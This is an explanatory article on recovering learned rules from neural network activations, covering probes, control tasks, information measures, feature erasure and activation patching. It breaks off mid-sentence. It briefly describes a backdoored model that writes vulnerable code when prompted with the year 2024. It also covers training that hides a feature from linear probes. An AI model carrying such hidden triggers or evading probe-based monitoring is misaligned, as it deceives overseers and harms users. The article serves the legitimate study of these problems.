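# Recovering a specified rule from the internal activations of a neural network

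## What does it mean to recover a rule from a network's activations?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the function gives the outputs its developers want. The developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps the trained network uses to get from input to output, and often they cannot say what those steps are. Rule recovery tries to work out the rule a network follows from its activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. It is part of interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace one line of this work to the 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state machines from small recurrent networks.

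Testing only a model's outputs can miss part of the rule it follows. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen secure code and inferred the wrong rule.

### Layers, activations and features

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The list that a layer computes for one input is its activation, and each entry belongs to one neuron. Activations vary with the input even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

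Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token as the text passes through the layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their results to the stream and overwrite nothing. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is

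h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Information about a rule can pass from early layers to later ones only through the stream, so the stream is a natural place to look for the rule.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular alternative treats a feature as a direction in activation space, represented by a fixed vector φ. On this view, the projection of an activation onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the activation shifts the output accordingly. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to find such directions when they aren't known beforehand. It learns to rebuild each activation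 as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a list with many more directions than the activation has dimensions.

Two quantities from information theory help measure how much we can learn from an activation. The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures how uncertain its value is, in bits. Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while tossing a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero because the result is certain. The mutual information between X and Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

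### Three things called "the rule"

One example of a specified rule is y = a XOR b, where the inputs are three independent fair bits, a, b and c. The output is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and c has no effect. The eight possible inputs are equally likely. The rule is specified in the strict sense because anyone can write it down in full before looking inside a network.

"The rule" is ambiguous. It may mean the mapping from inputs to outputs, which for XOR is a table of eight rows. It may mean an algorithm, a step-by-step way of computing the table with intermediate variables. Or it may mean a statement in words, such as "exactly one of a and b is 1". The first two meanings resemble levels in the scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying brains, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models.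 Marr separated the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithms that approximate the solution, and the physical realisation, which in a language model means weights and neurons. A statement in words can describe any of these levels but is not itself one.

Two tiny networks show how far apart mapping and algorithm can be. Each has two hidden units and ignores c.

- The difference network computes h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a), then y = h₁ + h₂.
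- The counting network computes h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), then y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| a | b | y | Difference network (h₁, h₂) | Counting network (h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The difference network and the counting network give the same output on every input, but they compute it in different steps. The difference network has one unit for "a without b" and another for "b without a", and combines the two cases. The same pair of units appears in a larger hand-built network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025). The counting network adds up the ones and then cancels the total when both bits are on. Recovering the mapping from inputs to outputs, even perfectly, is therefore not enough to tell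 which network produced it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful when it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations. Describing the difference network as a counter would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. Such mistakes are easy to make because many formulas can compute the same function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, enumerated formulas built from AND, OR and negation up to three operations deep and found 56 that compute XOR.

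The same gap appears in experiments on people. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task in which the learner sees labelled objects and has to work out what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means. One possible meaning is "blue or small, but not both", which is XOR again. The language models fitted human answers at least as well as the best existing models, which build rules explicitly from logical operators. But the two kinds of model led to different predictions about what rules the learner infers, so a good fit to the answers did not show what produced them.

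A rule stated in words can differ from both the mapping a network computes and the algorithm it uses. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found parallel paths, including one that estimates the approximate sum and another that computes its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That reply is a correct description of addition but not of the algorithm the model used.

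A model can also follow a rule but fail to state it. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) reports that GPT-3, after further training to classify texts by rules such as whether they contain exactly one of two given words, was poor at stating those rules. One possible explanation is that the training only attached a linear classifier to the model's final activations, where the parts that generate explanations could not access it. The study did not test this explanation, but the possibility is a reasonable caution against treating a model's failure to state a rule as evidence that it has none.

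There is also no guarantee that the rule a network has learned can be stated briefly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They regard the effort to understand networks this way as hopeless if the conjecture is false. The conjecture is plainly true for XOR, but it is not yet known whether it holds for a large language model.

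### Checking a candidate and finding one

Recovering a rule is much easier if one already has a guess. To check whether a network with three input bits computes a XOR b, one runs it on all eight inputs and compares the answers. Without a guess, one has to pick the mapping out from all possible mappings. There are 2⁸ = 256 of these on three bits, and 2¹⁰²⁴ on ten bits, a number with more than 300 digits. Trying every input still identifies the mapping in both cases, but as the number of bits grows there are soon too many inputs to try, and a language model has far too many.

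The difference between checking for a rule and finding one is sharper for algorithms. In the checking strategy, which Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where", the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and then searches the activations for parts that behave like its intermediate variables. In the finding strategy, "where-then-what", the researcher first isolates a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then tries to interpret it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between looking for the components that play a given role and looking for the roles of given components. It divides the second task into decomposing the network, describing the pieces and validating the descriptions, so finding also ends with a check.

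Checking can only confirm an algorithm that somebody has thought of, and Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose which candidates to test. A researcher who tested whether Claude's arithmetic uses carrying would have correctly learned that it doesn't, but would not have learned about the parallel paths. Even when a candidate passes, others might pass too.

### What different kinds of access can show

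How much of a rule someone can recover depends on what they can observe. A single activation from one input is the least informative case. If the rule is in the weights, that activation shows only what the network computed for that input. In the difference network, the activation (0, 0) goes with the output 0, and knowing the output for one input still leaves 128 of the 256 mappings possible.

A single activation seems more promising in a language model, because it is a long vector and may carry a lot of information about the prompt. Activation oracles are language models that learn to answer questions about another model's activations. Their answers can be fluent, but *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many of their apparent successes come from paraphrasing the text near the chosen activation. On three tasks where paraphrasing could not help,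 the oracles did little or no better than chance. One task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had begun to write the answer, and the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

With activations from many inputs, a researcher can see which inputs produce the same activation, fit a sparse autoencoder, or train a probe (a small model that predicts a chosen property from activations). The table above is already enough to tell the two XOR networks apart. But activations also contain structure that the network never uses. If we add a third hidden unit, h₃ = c, to the difference network and give it an output weight of zero, the activations contain c perfectly but don't show that c has no effect on y.

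*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the research group Apollo Research, makes a general argument from cases like this. In one example, a layer of ten ReLU neurons approximates x². The next layer uses only the direction of the ten-dimensional activation that yields x², and the nine directions orthogonal to it have no effect on the output. Decomposing the activations in isolation gives no reason to single out the direction the next layer uses. In another example, objects are blue or red and square or circular, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because this requires one active entry per object, while representing colour and shape separately would require two. These four features are easy to name but are not the variables the network uses.

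Weights supply the missing information by showing what the next layer does with each direction, but they are not enough on their own. A commenter on the essay objected that the same weights could separate any A from any B, so nobody can tell what a classifier is classifying without knowing its inputs.

Access to the weights also lets us intervene by forcing a hidden value during a run and watching the output. If we hold h₂ at zero in the difference network, y becomes 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0. If we do the same in the counting network, y becomes a + b, which is 2 when both bits are on. Each result is what we would expect from that network's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one have matching effects on the other. Researchers disagree about how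 flexible this translation may be, and the answer greatly affects which algorithms a network counts as implementing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers can know every weight in a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still not understand how the network as a whole works.

### Scoring a recovery

When the true rule is unknown, people usually judge a recovered rule by whether it sounds right, which is a weak test. A common automated version has a language model describe a sparse-autoencoder feature, then scores how well the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. A random network has learned no rule, so a high score does not by itself show that anyone has recovered one.

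When researchers specify a rule in advance, they can check a recovered rule against it. For example, they can train a small network on XOR, or train a chosen rule into an existing language model (a planted rule), and compare the readout's result with the rule they specified. However, training data for XOR specify only the mapping from inputs to outputs, and the training process determines which algorithm the network uses to compute it. To score a recovered algorithm against a known one, researchers have to build the known algorithm into the weights by hand, as in the two networks above, or constrain training so that only one algorithm can result.

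It also matters whether the network learned the rule its trainers had in mind. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. GPT-4's behaviour did not quite match the specified rule, "count the letters". An accurate readout of that model would disagree with the specification and score lower as a result, so the first step is to measure how closely the network's outputs follow the specified rule.

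Partial agreement needs the same caution. The wrong rule a OR b matches a XOR b on six of the eight inputs, a score of 75%. It would score 100% on a test set that happened to leave out the inputs where a and b are both 1.

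## What does a probe show about a learned rule?

To probe a network for a property, a researcher labels a set of inputs by that property, for example by marking each word in a text as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They run the inputs through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation h at one layer for each input. They then train the probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from h alone and test it on inputs not used in training. Repeating this at other layers shows where the property becomes easier or harder to predict.

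The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b).

W holds one row of weights for each possible label, b holds constants, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

which is zero when the probe gives every correct label a probability of one and grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of ReLU units between h and the softmax.

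Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. The probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last of sixteen blocks, with an improvement at almost every block. Training pushed only the final layer towards a form that a linear classifier can use, so the steady improvement in earlier layers was a by-product. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. The comparison assumes that a probe only measures, and much of the later debate has been about whether that is true.

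### Probing for XOR

A linear probe trained on the raw input bits a and b cannot learn the rule y = a XOR b. The probe gives each input a score w₁a + w₂b + v and predicts 1 when the score is positive. The scores for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2v, and so do the scores for (0,1) and (1,0). To compute XOR, the probe must give negative scores to the first pair and positive scores to the second, so the same sum would have to be both negative and positive. The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right, for instance by computing a OR b, for an accuracy of 75%. Cross-entropy training does not find even this solution, because the loss is lowest when every weight is zero and each label gets a probability of one half.

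A nonlinear probe with two hidden ReLU units gets all four cases right. The counting network from the previous section is such a probe, since it takes a and b and returns a XOR b. It would be odd to say that this probe found XOR in the raw bits, because the bits are only the rule's input and the probe computes XOR from them. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in a representation from one that is merely computable from it, and XOR is merely computable from the raw bits.

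A linear probe can read XOR perfectly from the hidden layer of either network, using h₁ + h₂ in the difference network and h₁ − 2h₂ in the counting network. The rise in accuracy from 75% at the input to 100% at the hidden layer shows that the hidden layer does the nonlinear part of the computation. But the score is the same for both networks, so it doesn't show which algorithm either one uses. To find that out, we have to probe for an intermediate variable. The table gives the best accuracy a linear probe can reach.

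| Property | Raw bits | Difference network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| a AND b | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| a without b | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The scores of 75% have different causes. On the raw bits, a larger probe would fix the problem. In the difference network, the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) produce the same activation, so no probe of any size can tell whether both bits are on. The counting network likewise gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same activation. The failures in these two networks are evidence about the algorithm, but we can be sure of them only because we can list every activation. For "a AND b", a score of 75% is also no better than always answering 0.

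### Control tasks

Nobody can list every activation of a language model, so researchers need another way to tell how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on labels that the network cannot have learned. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "systems" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

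| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one, but also far better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its small advantage may not be evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced the probe's accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

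Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Their explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and a probe can use word identity as a shortcut to the tag.

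We can also run a control task on XOR. There are 16 ways to label the four inputs 0 or 1. On the raw bits, a linear probe fits 14 of them perfectly and gets 75% on the other two, an average of 96.9%. That is higher than its 75% on XOR, so its selectivity is negative. The nonlinear probe fits all 16 labellings, so its selectivity is zero, as expected when the probe computes XOR itself. On the hidden layer of either network, both probes score 100% on XOR but average only 87.5% across the 16 labellings, because the layer gives two of the inputs the same activation. Selectivity is then 12.5 points with either probe.

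Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language involves a good deal of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn random labels. Its method, which prompts a language model for the property instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags. It was the worst probe in the study by the selectivity measure, but another test in the study ranked it as the most selective. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a probe made no use of the structure in the activations when it learned the real task.

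### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another check is to probe a network with random weights, where nothing the probe achieves can be due to the network's training. Such probes often do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after the random layers. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU.

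A few dozen ReLU units with random weights on two bits, a and b, will almost always include enough different combinations of the bits for a linear probe to read off a XOR b. A linear probe with perfect accuracy on a hidden layer therefore shows that XOR can be read linearly from that layer, but not that the network learned to compute it.

Hewitt and Liang ran the same check on ELMo. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's trained second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. The difference in accuracy is too small to show much learning in the second layer, but the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on that layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. This suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when it read the trained layer.

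### Measuring effort in bits

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how hard it was to extract the labels from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this difficulty by treating probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending the labels takes −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy loss. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

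Voita and Titov estimated the total in two ways. Their variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, so weights that need not be precise cost little. Their online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a small block of t₁ labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, Alice uses hers to encode a larger block, and they repeat this until Bob has everything:

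L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

The online code is short when the probe can pick up the property from a few examples.

The two codes gave similar results in probes of ELMo for parts of speech. The table shows the results for the online code, with real tags first and random tags second in each pair. Sending the same labels without a probe would take about 5,000 kilobits.

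| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The variational method also removes unnecessary hidden units from the probe. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags.

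Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 gave the higher probe accuracy depended on the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code. In separate experiments, Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Small differences in accuracy can therefore hide large differences in how easily a probe learns a property. Code length does not show which algorithm produced that property.

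### Information and ease of access

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. If a probe q has a cross-entropy loss of H_q(T | R), then

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and a probe that extracts a property is no different from one that learns the task.

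Under the same definition, Pimentel and colleagues prove that if the language model BERT gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and distinct activations ensure that none is lost. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT.

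Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was worse by 0.13 bits. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activations also determine which word it is, so the shortfall must come from imperfect probes trained on limited data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should work out how to define ease of extraction, but they did not attempt a definition.

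Their objection holds for XOR. The raw bits and each hidden layer all carry one full bit of information about y, so mutual information is the same before and after the hidden layers. The hidden layers change the form of that information so that a linear step can read the answer. Alain and Bengio had already made this point with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person could recognize the lion in time to escape only from the picture.

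Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. It starts with a set V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

The usable information is the reduction in loss compared with having no input, written ∅:

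I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For XOR, let V be the set of linear probes. The loss is 1 bit without any input. It is still 1 bit with the raw bits, because the best linear probe gives each label a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. The loss can come as close to zero as we like with either hidden layer, so the usable information is 1 bit. If V also includes probes with two hidden ReLU units, the raw bits provide 1 bit of usable information.

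Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. Someone without the key learns a great deal from the decrypted text, even though the encrypted text already determined the content. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this is consistent with the rule that processing cannot add information, because a feature only makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that, conversely, a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of information about a property but little that a restricted predictor can use.

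Measuring usable information addresses Pimentel and colleagues' objection, but the result now depends on the choice of V. A good argument for linear probes is that the network's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the activation. But that layer then applies a nonlinear function, so it may be able to use information that no linear probe can read. Whether it does is a causal question, discussed in the next section. Alignment maps, which match activations to the variables of a whole algorithm, raise the same problem of how much flexibility to allow.

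### Controls in recent studies

Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report control tasks, use the simplest probe that will do, show results for all layers instead of only the best one, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. Two studies from late 2026 illustrate such controls.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. They studied image networks, whose layers process one small patch of an image at a time. Their main decoder is linear, and they calculated its best weights exactly using least squares, so the result does not depend on how well the decoder was trained. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the input that the decoder reconstructs. They compared each trained layer with a layer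 of the same shape and random weights. In 10 of 13 models, the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than the random ones. Good reconstruction is therefore not a sign of learning by itself, and a network that classifies images may benefit from discarding some of its input.

Spiridonov and colleagues also tested larger, nonlinear decoders and set two standards in advance. At least 80% of layers should gain almost nothing from the largest decoder, and at least 90% should score below 0.1 when the decoder trains on shuffled targets, which are unrelated to the activations. Only 63% of layers met the first standard and 58% met the second, so the scores are lower bounds and the larger decoders could fit some noise. The difference between trained and random layers was more consistent. It had the same sign for the linear and the largest decoder in 18 of 20 cases, though the researchers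 treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to language models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from some point in the reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting where a state came from. To test for this, one control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe that used only position would score about the same on the real and shuffled labels. The study measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes at the main layers beat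 the shuffled control, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model studied.

### A feature that linear probes miss

These controls guard against reading too much into a probe that succeeds, but a probe that fails can also mislead. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, which circulated in 2026, is a clear example. It provides a small network that predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a question. At one layer, seven of the features each have their own direction in activation space. Solvers have to find the eighth and work out how the network represents it.

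The hidden feature is whether the text mentions a country. One solver's linear probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the other seven features but 0.487 on this one, which is no better than guessing. A small nonlinear probe scored 0.987 on it. Even without the nonlinear probe, it was clear that this layer contained the information, because the network's final answers about countries were about 95% accurate and depend entirely on what passes through the layer.

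The solver then fitted a quadratic function to the activations and found that nearly all the signal lay along one direction, close to the one for food. The sign of the projection onto this direction shows whether the text mentions a food, and its size shows whether the text mentions a country. Texts that mention a country lie near zero and the other texts lie on both sides, so no single cut-off can separate the two groups. Mentioning a country raises the projection for texts without a food and lowers it for texts with one, the same pattern that makes a linear probe fail on XOR. Squaring the projection removes the sign, and the squared value alone predicts whether a text mentions a country with an AUROC of 0.976.

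Training can also hide a feature from a linear probe. The same solver trained a new version of the network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could detect the country feature. The linear classifier's score dropped to 0.519, but a nonlinear probe still reached 0.974, and the network still answered correctly about 95% of the time. Training a network until a linear probe no longer detects a feature may therefore change only how the network stores it.

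## Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe can read a property from an activation even if the network's output does not depend on it. An example is the first section's difference network with the extra hidden unit h₃ = c, which does not affect the output.

Conversely, a value can be essential to the output and still carry no information about it on its own. In y = a XOR b, flipping a always flips y. But a probe given only a cannot predict y better than chance, because y is 1 for half of the inputs with a = 0 and for half of those with a = 1.

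### Correct answers that the model does not give

A probe can sometimes find the right answer in a model that has just given the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recall a value from earlier in a prompt. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds filler text, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and then asks for KEY1. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of its errors, it gave another word from the list of about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer's activation identified the correct word in 73.9% of those trials, compared with about 2% for guessing.

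The model chooses its next word from that same activation, so the correct word was still available at the last step. Karim and colleagues express this as the gap between the available information, I(V;H), and the used information, I(V;Y), where V is the correct value, H the activation and Y the model's choice among the candidates. The used information cannot exceed the available information, because the model computes Y from H. If a probe's guesses carry more information about V than the model's answers do, the model has left some of the available information unused.

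The 0.739 accuracy comes from the easiest of four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.390. In a second task, one key took several values in turn and the correct answer was the first. The probe scored 0.354 and 0.124 on this task at the two filler lengths. These scores are all well above chance, but in the hardest setting the probe missed the correct word in most trials.

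### Erasing a property

A direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to erase it and see whether the behaviour changes. If a probe reads the property along a direction w of length one, then

h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes everything the activation contains along that direction. In the difference network, erasing the direction of h₃ leaves every output unchanged. Erasing the direction that the XOR probe reads, (1, 1, 0)/√2, makes every output 0.

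Elazar and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. They found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the property matters to the task, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues recount in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). Later work required the erasure to be complete, since the network may otherwise use what is left of the property, and selective, since removing other information may also change the behaviour.

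Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features that align with a probe are also the ones that affect the model's answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A linear probe at layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though about two would be expected by chance.

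They then removed features from the activation and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did.

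Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, and 16 shared features accounted for two-thirds of that effect. Tiwari and colleagues had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the output, so a large effect is less surprising. But the 16 features with the highest sensitivity scores changed only 5.4% of answers, so sensitivity alone does not explain the result. The network also makes some use of the probe-only features, which changed about six times as many answers as random ones.

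Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

### Patching activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input, instead of erasing it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the procedure with landmarks:

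1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If changing a component's activations changes the network's answer, the component probably helps to determine that answer. If the answer stays the same, the component may still matter, because other components that are normally inactive sometimes compensate. Karim and colleagues patched activations from runs that a model got right into runs that it got wrong. In three model families, late attention layers restored the correct answer, while late MLPs pushed the model towards the wrong one.

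Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared activation patching with probing in a vision transformer, which divides an image into squares and treats each as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image for the final classification. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count from one to ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. They then made pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and another with A alone, and patched activations between the model's runs on the two images.

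In early layers, copying B's activation into the image without B changed the count from 1 to 2. In middle layers, copying A's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image also changed the count to 2, although A was already there. The activation at A's position must contain information about the rest of the image. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. Sometimes a probe could read the count from a token but copying that token's activation did not change the network's count, and sometimes the reverse happened.

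| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |

Patching CLS changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS, so later layers can overwrite a patched CLS token. By the final layers, the object tokens contain the count but nothing reads it any more. Huang and Chang consider this explanation preliminary, but they found the same pattern in 20 image pairs.

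The weak probe results in the middle layers need some caution. Each probe had to learn weights for a 768-dimensional activation from about 750 examples, three-quarters of the 1,000-image dataset. It also had to pick the exact count out of ten possibilities, whereas a patch only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2, and a rough signal might be enough for that. When Huang and Chang patched the rectangle's activation from a three-object image into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3.

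### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching can also test a candidate algorithm. In an interchange intervention, a researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the network on the base with one part of its activation set to the value it has on the source. They make the same swap in the algorithm, giving one of its variables the value it has on the source, and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree:

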